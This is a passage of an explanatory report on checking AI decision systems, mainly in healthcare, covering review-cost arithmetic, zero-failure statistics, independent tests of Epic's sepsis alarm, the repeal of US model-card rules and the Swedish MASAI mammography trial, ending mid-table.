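# Verifying and Auditing AI Decision Systems in Healthcare, Energy and Defence

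## What it means to check an AI decision system, and what checking costs

An AI decision system is software with a learned or automated component whose output makes, recommends or ranks decisions. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who need attention, network operators use them to run power equipment, and armed forces use them to find and rank targets. Some outputs will be wrong, so users need a way to catch errors, or at least to know how many to expect. Outsiders tested one sepsis alarm only after hospitals had started using it, and it is still an open question who checked it and when. The same question has been open for AI-assisted targeting since a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

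"Checking" an AI decision system covers several kinds of work, done by different people at different times and at very different costs. Not all of these people can switch the system off, and some can only write about it.

### One system, and the words for checking it

A hypothetical hospital buys software to read chest X-rays. The vendor has fitted a statistical model to old X-rays with known diagnoses. The model scores each new image for collapsed lung, and the software moves high-scoring images to the front of the radiologists' queue.

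This is mostly decision support, because the system recommends and the rules leave the decision to a person. If the software sent low-scoring patients home without anyone looking at the image, that would be autonomous operation, in which the output takes effect without a person approving each case. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a radiologist with ten minutes left and sixty images to read may approve whatever the software proposes. Reordering the queue is already autonomous, since nobody approves the new order, and a patient whom the software wrongly puts last has to wait.

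Verification is checking that a system meets its stated specification. If the contract promises a score within thirty seconds and a flag on 90% of the collapsed lungs in a reference set, an engineer can verify both. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in real use. Here that means checking whether patients with collapsed lungs get treatment sooner in this hospital, with its portable scanners and night shifts. Software can pass verification and fail validation when the specification left out something that mattered. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a similar distinction and adds that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but that learned components often come without a specification to verify against. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and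 colleagues, 2024) instead ties verification to the design of the model and validation to its evaluation before deployment. Because usage varies, a vendor who calls a product "validated" may mean only that it scored well on the vendor's own data.

External validation, which tests the model on data from places or people not used to build it, is the stronger test. The X-ray model might, for example, have learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert after diagnosing a collapsed lung. It would then do very well on the vendor's archive and badly on new arrivals in an emergency department.

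Medical testing commonly uses three measures. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. The software flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) is 90%. It correctly leaves 9,405 of the other 9,900 unflagged, so its specificity (the share of images without a collapsed lung that it leaves unflagged) is 95%. The remaining 495 are false alarms, so the radiologists see 585 flags, of which 90 are real. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) is about 15%.

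This gets worse as the condition gets rarer. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test never gives a false positive, its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true cases, is 100%. If it wrongly flags just 1 healthy person in 13,000, that value drops to 4.9%. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% has much less effect, reducing the value from 4.9% to 4.5%.

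All these figures describe a particular period. Drift is a change in data or conditions after deployment that makes a model's measured performance out of date. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can cause it.

### The points at which a check can occur

**Tests before release** are usually the developer's job. Most are statistical, meaning the developer runs the system on many cases and counts the errors. As Levene and colleagues point out, a wrong output from a conventional sorting program reveals a bug, whereas developers judge a learned system by its share of correct decisions and expect some to be wrong. The exception is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range. For the X-ray software, such a proof might establish that no brightness change of up to 2% can remove the flag from a given image, but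 not that the flag was right. Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection about machine perception generally, and add that methods which guarantee stability under small changes have so far worked only on relatively simple systems.

Developers also tend to test only part of the system the hospital buys. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model alone and 3% to the full system. In the hospital, the full system includes the link to the scanner, the queue and the staff.

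**Approval by a second party** comes next, from a regulator, a purchasing committee or a military command. Rejecting a system is easiest at this stage because nobody depends on it yet. But the approver decides only once, largely on evidence the applicant has prepared, and the product will keep changing afterwards.

A **run-time check** is a separate mechanism that tests each output during operation and can block or replace it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft under AI control that has to stay inside a set block of airspace. If it leaves, a conventional navigation system detects the violation and conventional guidance takes over. Engineers can build and test this check by ordinary methods, without understanding the AI. Such a check is harder to build when it would itself need to perceive the world. Simple code can confirm that a file is a chest X-ray of an adult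 at the right resolution, but to confirm that the lung has collapsed, the hospital would need a second image-reading model, with much the same weaknesses as the first. Checks can also be wrong, and a crude one intervenes too often.

**Human review** is a person's examination of an output, with authority to change or reject it. A well-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led to rejecting it. (Bloomfield and Rushby use the term more broadly, for people who either trust the automation completely or ignore it.) A person's presence is therefore weak evidence that review is effective. In an industry opinion piece, *Accountability Is A Design Property*, Cockburn (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether the person could have changed the outcome competently, reliably and with authority. He argues that reviewers who lack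 the time, training or visibility to do so end up with the liability without having had control.

**Monitoring after release** would let a hospital notice drift. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that every piece of evidence about a system should carry the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves decisions, as Srivastava acknowledges, but it is a sensible answer to a real problem. It doesn't solve the harder problem of finding out whether the system was right in individual cases. If the X-ray software wrongly clears a patient who then goes to a different hospital, the first hospital's figures won't show the error.

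**Audit or inquiry afterwards** depends on records kept beforehand. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, take the aircraft flight recorder as their model, but stress that people still have to investigate, weighing the recorder's data together with testimony and physical evidence. For the X-ray software, useful records would include the image, the score, the version of the model, and the time at which a radiologist opened the file. Without that time, an inquiry into a death could not tell whether the radiologist overlooked a collapsed lung or did not see the image in time.

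### Independence, access and authority to stop

An audit is a structured examination of a system and its records against stated criteria, by someone other than its builders or users. This definition requires some independence, but formal separation alone does not guarantee much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, but its conditions for independence also apply to a hospital supplier. Their shared aim is that an auditor should lose nothing by reporting bad news. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships with the company. Standard terms of engagement should stop the company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people who move between the company and the audit firm, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also recommends alternatives to the usual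 arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor.

Auditors need access to evidence as well as independence, and the two can conflict. The people who know the X-ray software best work for its vendor. An outside academic may have no stake in the result but also no training data, no error logs and no way of knowing which version the hospital runs. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must trust the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, though they concede that nobody can yet carry out such an audit. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail.

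Another condition is the authority to stop the system. A checker who can only publish a fault needs someone else to act on it. A regulator can withdraw a product, a head of radiology can turn it off in one department, and a radiologist can reject one output at a time. A checker can have any of these powers without meeting the other two conditions. The vendor's own safety team may have full access and the power to halt a release but depend on the vendor for its salaries.

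AI audit practice falls well short of certification in aerospace, which Davis and colleagues describe as requiring independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. A claim about the whole system therefore needs a test of the whole system. They reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model, and nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The review also notes that practices called AI audits often lack independent oversight. Healthcare was the most common field of application, at about a third of the documents. Even there, only 25.6% of the digital health technologies in use in NHS organisations were fully assured under the health service's own safety standards, according to research cited by Cockburn.

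### When human review pays

Reviewing every output takes staff time and delays the decision. Whether it is worth it depends on four quantities:

- *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects
- *H*, the harm done by a wrong output that gets through
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one output, including the cost of delay

Without review, the expected harm per output is e × H. With review, only the undetected share of errors gets through, and the expected harm is e × (1 − d) × H. The difference is what review saves, so review pays when

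**e × d × H > c**

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, each missed error does harm worth 10,000, and each review costs 20 in the same currency. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 per output, three times the cost of the review. If the reviewer rushes and catches only 15%, the saving falls to 15, which is less than the review costs. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 20% of errors.

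This calculation holds the cost at 20, which is reasonable when most of the cost comes from delay or interruption. If a hurried review took a quarter of the time and cost only 5, its net gain would be 10 per output, compared with 40 for the careful review.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten errors are obvious and cause harm worth 2,000 each, while the tenth is subtle and causes harm worth 82,000. The average harm is still 10,000. A reviewer who catches two-thirds of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones detects 60% of all errors but saves only 12 per output, so the review can lose money despite its high detection rate.

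Reviewers also make errors of their own. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and *K* the harm each time. Correct outputs make up 1 − e of the total, and the condition becomes

**e × d × H > c + (1 − e) × f × K**

With K at 2,000, a reviewer who overrules 1% of correct outputs adds 19.8 to the cost, and careful review is still worthwhile, at 60 against 39.8. At 3% the added cost is 59.4 and review no longer is. The break-even rate is close to 2%. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 in this example, so overruling even a small share of them adds a lot to the cost.

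Srivastava similarly calculates the expected loss from a failure by multiplying its probability, the probability that it does harm despite the controls, and the average severity of that harm. He restricts the calculation to harms that have a natural measure, and refuses to convert the others into money to get a total. That is a fair objection to the H above when the harm is a death. The formula is still useful for showing what a hospital would have to know, and the hospital is least likely to know *d*. Bloomfield and Rushby describe automation bias but don't give a rate for it. Srivastava counts a safeguard as reducing risk only once someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. For the X-ray software, that could mean slipping images with known wrong scores into the ordinary queue on a busy night and counting how many the radiologists correct.

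### What a run without failures shows

The error rate *e* usually comes from a test, and it is hard to estimate when the test finds no errors. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds. After 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but this result does not show that it is zero.

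A short calculation gives the limit. Let p be the true failure rate and let the n trials be independent. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

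**p ≈ 3/n**

When n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications from keyhole operations in series of more than 30 patients. For the 100 patients without heart monitors, the rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk.

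A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula) to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. If one trial fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7 and the tester needs about 4,700 trials. If the claim is that the X-ray software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs, only images of collapsed lungs count as trials. The invented hospital sees 100 of these a year, so its test would take 30 years.

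Testing alone is impractical for systems that must meet the highest reliability requirements. The standard for airliners is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the necessary test would take around 115,000 years. Engineers can still certify aircraft because their prior understanding of the design lets them gain more confidence from a feasible amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is not currently achievable for machine learning, which is their main reason for preferring run-time checks.

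A run of trials without failures is also weak evidence for distinguishing a bad system from a somewhat better one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds that the system has the higher rate rather than the lower one fall only to 0.77 times their starting value.

The upper bound 3/n is also a poor estimate of *e* for the review formula, because it is close to the worst failure rate the data allow. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decision calculations. In the illustrative figures, the bound after 300 clean trials is 1%, and careful review appears to save 60 per output. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average of about 0.33%,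 and review then saves just under 20, slightly less than it costs. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves the estimated rate again. The paper recommends using whatever real information exists about the likely rate and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

All of this depends on conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent, so ten X-rays from each of 300 patients do not count as 3,000 trials. Bloomfield and Rushby also require that testers draw cases at random from actual use and judge every result correctly, and that the future resemble the past. On judging results, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harms before believing a report that there were none. If the radiologist who supplied the "true" diagnosis had already seen the software's score, some of the software's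 errors will have been recorded as successes.

Even a perfect test's result applies only to the conditions tested. The 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate of one version of the software, on the scanners and patients in the test. If the hospital installs a new scanner, the old bound may still be roughly right or may be badly wrong, and the hospital cannot determine which from the old data. The problem is worse in war, where an opponent searches for inputs that make the system fail. Those inputs are not a random sample, so 3/n no longer limits how often the system will fail.

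## A hospital sepsis alarm tested by outsiders after it was in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It plays a part in about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model meant to warn staff before sepsis sets in, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Until researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in June 2021, hospitals deciding how far to trust the alarm had to rely mainly on Epic's own figures.

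### How a score becomes an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic built the model on pooled data from three health care organisations, which the company has not named. The software recalculates each patient's score every 20 minutes.

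Each hospital sets its own threshold. Epic suggests a value from 5 to 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. The software provides decision support, meaning that it alerts the staff when a score reaches the threshold, and they decide what, if anything, to do.

Epic's fact sheet listed the model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

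### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan. They had no part in building the model but had access to its scores because their institution used it. They identified sepsis by clinical criteria and counted only the scores from before a patient met those criteria. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

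*External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) gives the counts behind that figure. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It flagged 18% of all stays (6,971). Clinicians had not given antibiotics in time to 183 of the 843 septic patients it flagged. These 183 are the best available measure of what the alarm could have added to ordinary care.

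The counts give a sensitivity of 33% (843 of 2,552) and a specificity of 83% (29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis). The prevalence, meaning the share of stays with sepsis, was 6.6%. The positive predictive value follows from these three numbers:

**PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

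In 1,000 stays, 66 patients have sepsis and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 (17%) of the other 934. So 22 of 181 alerts are right, about one in eight. Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1. Even if the model had caught every case, only 29% of alerts would have been right. Raising the specificity to 95%, with two-thirds of cases still missed, would have brought that share to 32%.

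Staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis, and clinicians had already treated most of those cases on time. To find one patient who was treated late, staff would have had to check 38. If each check takes a nurse ten minutes, that is more than six hours of work, compared with 80 minutes to find any case of sepsis. The extra work might still be worth it to save a life, provided nurses keep taking the alerts seriously after dozens of checks that find no late-treated patient.

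Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alarms after receiving many false or redundant ones. It lowers *d*, the share of errors that human review catches, for true alerts as well as false ones. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic sepsis alerts across four health systems when the pandemic began, although cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. Fierce Healthcare puts the rise at 43%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported receiving too many. The hospital could pause the alerts on its own authority, but only in its own wards.

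Epic disputed the Michigan result. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which using its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis deaths. It also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's reply about the 183 patients.

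The objection about the threshold somewhat weakens the finding on false alarms, although 6 is within Epic's suggested range. It doesn't affect the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides were predicting different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and billing practices vary between hospitals. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team concedes that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but calls a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

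### Credit for what the doctors already suspected

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 8 a.m. and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score rises and an alert appears at 8:20. By 2 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation counts the alert as a correct prediction made more than five hours ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

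Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent skill came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They counted a patient as septic if he or she met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Medicare agency's rule, which requires two signs of whole-body inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. They then looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (which builds up in the blood of very ill patients), because any of these suggested that a clinician was already thinking of sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

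They scored the same model three times. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It was 0.62, close to the 2021 study's result, when they used only the scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also dropped every score from after the first order that suggested sepsis, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In this last test, the alarm caught 20% of cases and 5% of its alerts were right. Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

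Early scores might instead be worse simply because the record contains less. To test this, the researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when it had to score patients earlier. That drop of 0.09 shows roughly how much any model loses by starting sooner, and the Epic model lost 0.15. This crude comparison suggests that leaked suspicion accounts for a good part of the Epic model's drop but not all of it. The study also covers just one medical centre, and a lactate test is only a sign that someone may have been worried.

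The formal onset time is a poor target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition. A model that alerts three hours before the patient meets Sepsis-3 can therefore still be four hours later than the average clinician.

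### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Independent evidence was again slow to arrive. An emergency-department validation appeared in 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first multicentre validation, published in February 2026 and covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. By then 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic's August 2025 count, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

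To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
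| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new model is an improvement. Its AUROC barely changes when the test stops at the clinicians' first order, so it does not seem to depend on their suspicions as the old model did. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, with positive predictive values of 7% to 14%.

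The differences between sites matter as much as the averages. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, its alarm would have missed many more cases, and Michigan could not have foreseen this from MetroHealth's results.

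The results also depend on how testers count. The table treats each hospital stay as one prediction, but a nurse sees separate alerts and may want to know whether a particular alert means sepsis in the next 12 hours. By that standard, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. An 8-hour pause after each alert would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but it could not make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, and choices about what to count and when to stop counting probably explain some of that range.

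The 2026 figures have several limits. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that window. At Michigan, those were 30% of sepsis cases. Every site had tuned the model first, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. The evidence on how the first version affected care is thin and mixed. Epic's 4% figure suggests a benefit, but Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

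### Testing and monitoring the model locally

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Their method, together with the work on timing, suggests a sequence like this:

1. Decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Software can apply Sepsis-3 to old records automatically, but its labels agree imperfectly with physicians' judgement, so doctors should read a sample of charts themselves.
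2. Run the model silently. It scores real patients as they arrive, and nobody sees the scores. A hospital that already relies on an alarm may find this hard. The four health systems could not silence both versions for a comparison because patient care depended on having one.
3. Discard every score from after the first order that suggests suspicion of sepsis.
4. Choose a threshold from what remains. The useful outputs are the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the number of alerts per ward per shift, with separate figures by age, sex and race.
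5. Settle who answers an alert, and how long the software stays quiet afterwards.
6. Switch the alerts on, and name someone who has the authority to switch them off.

The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ m² patients with sepsis. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs 369. At the 3.3% sepsis rate of the four-system study, it would have to score about 11,200 encounters to find them. A large hospital might do that in a few months, but a small one with 2,000 encounters a year would need more than five years. With a margin of 10 points, the small hospital would need 92 cases, which would take about 17 months.

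Drift monitoring repeats part of this work for as long as the alarm runs. Every week, staff can count the alerts and check that laboratory results and drug orders still reach the model in the expected form. Every few months, once there are enough cases, they can recalculate the sepsis rate, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value. They should agree beforehand on what change will trigger an investigation, and retest after a software update or when the hospital's mix of patients changes.

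The pandemic shows why one measure isn't enough. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC might have seen nothing wrong while alerts overwhelmed its nurses. Tracking only the alert count would also have misled it, because more than a quarter of patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified.

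A harder problem is that a working alarm changes the data that staff use to judge it. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if someone has taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and a patient who might otherwise not have met the definition then counts as a "correct" prediction. An alert can also lead to treatment so early that the patient never meets the definition, and the hospital records a false alarm. Wong and colleagues checked that sepsis rates had not shifted after the new model came into use, but they say the field has no standard solution.

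### How many hospitals test

Many hospitals do not test predictive models on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures imply that about a quarter of all US hospitals were using predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test.

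Hospitals with high operating margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to test their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also notes that local evaluation was more common for models built in-house than for those that came with the electronic health record. The reverse would be safer, since a small hospital with a ready-made model knows least about how the model was built. It also has the fewest cases to test with, so being willing to test won't be enough to fix the problem.

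ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, reports from a later survey that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could refer to anything from a silent trial to a few hours' work on a spreadsheet.

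### The federal transparency rule

ONC (2024), the same office under its older and now restored name, issued a rule meant to let hospitals that can't run a good test of their own at least read how the developer ran theirs. The rule was part of the office's certification programme for health records. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified records to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, and 99% of hospitals have them. From the start of 2025, the rule required developers to follow risk management requirements and to supply "source attributes" for predictive tools, which Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* describes as a view into how a tool was developed, trained and validated. People in the field call the result a model card.

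ONC has repealed them. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) gives December 28, 2026 as the effective date. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, far fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it does remove both the model cards and the risk management duties. Developers will still have to comply with their contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for products that count as medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

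The argument for removal is mostly that it would reduce the burden on developers. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the original, wider proposal would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 hours each. It is unclear how much of that saving came from model cards. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

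The California Attorney General (2026) was among those who wanted to keep the cards, and compared them to a nutrition label in a letter to ONC. Mondaq calls the requirements some of the only federal transparency guardrails for AI in healthcare. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that other commenters argued deregulation would leave hospitals to verify products themselves, and that hospitals might pay extra for features that used to be standard. ONC answered that customers probably pay for those features already and may now see the price separately. It also assumes that developers will spend the savings on new technology rather than cut their prices.

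ONC is right that nobody has shown that the cards improved care, but they had been compulsory for less than a year when it proposed to drop them, which left little time to show it. The sepsis model suggests how a good card could help. A buyer in 2018 who knew that the model used antibiotics as an input, and that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, would have had reason to suspect both faults that researchers later documented. The card could not have shown how large those faults were on the buyer's own wards. From December, a hospital that wants to know even a model's inputs and how its developer identified the condition will have to require that information in the contract.

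## AI in breast cancer screening: a randomised trial of less human reading

Screening mammography is the routine X-raying of women without symptoms to find breast cancer early. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination, and many countries are short of radiologists. In April 2021 a public screening programme in southern Sweden began testing whether software could pick out the examinations that need only one radiologist. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), addressed a harder question than the sepsis alarm because it removed a human check, whereas the alarm added a warning to ordinary care.

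### Two readers, or a score and one reader

Double reading exists because a single radiologist misses some cancers. The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), cites a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. Since Swedish screening finds about five cancers per 1,000, that is roughly one cancer in twelve. Double reading also requires a second look at every examination, and nearly all of them are normal.

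Screening programmes differ in how independently the two readers work. Germany uses two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Malmö, 16 radiologists read the images from all four of the trial's screening sites, and the second reader sees the first reader's decision. Readers can send a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

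For women in the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the score of every examination they read. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists consulted after first looking at the images without the marks.

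So the software operated autonomously when it assigned one reader or two, but on recall it only gave decision support.

The control group had standard double reading without AI. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images. With about 40,000 women in each group at the first analysis, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, family history and unmeasured factors, so the researchers could attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the reading method. Comparing different hospitals or different years would not rule out the effect of such factors.

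Neither the women nor the radiographers knew who was in which group. The radiologists had to know, but they rolled a six-sided die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so those who favoured AI could not choose the AI group. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

### What a detection rate leaves out

The number of cancers that radiologists find at screening is quick to obtain, but it is easy to misread. A woman whose tumour they miss gets a clear result, and the figures don't distinguish her from a healthy woman. The count also rises when a method finds tumours that would never have caused harm.

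An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes these cancers as more aggressive and more often fatal than those that screening detects. Some are unavoidable because they grow quickly or lie hidden in dense tissue. But Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If less human reading leads to more missed tumours, some of them should later appear as interval cancers.

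This is why the trial's primary outcome was the interval cancer rate, even though measuring it meant following every woman for at least two years. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but MASAI did not measure deaths.

### The early results

The investigators planned a safety analysis once the trial reached 80,000 women, without waiting for data on interval cancers. They could have halted the trial if the detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They extracted the data in September 2022 and had a preliminary result a week later. The detection rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000.

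The trial could have been stopped at that point, but by then about 40,000 women had already had AI-supported screening, and enrolment ended that December. Until then, the unit monitored its overall recall rate, because a fall below the usual 2.1% might have meant that readers were missing cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the trial's later analyses. The trial eventually randomised 105,934 women.

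| Analysis | Outcome | AI-supported reading (95% CI) | Standard double reading (95% CI) | Comparison (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 80,020 women | Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) | ratio 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
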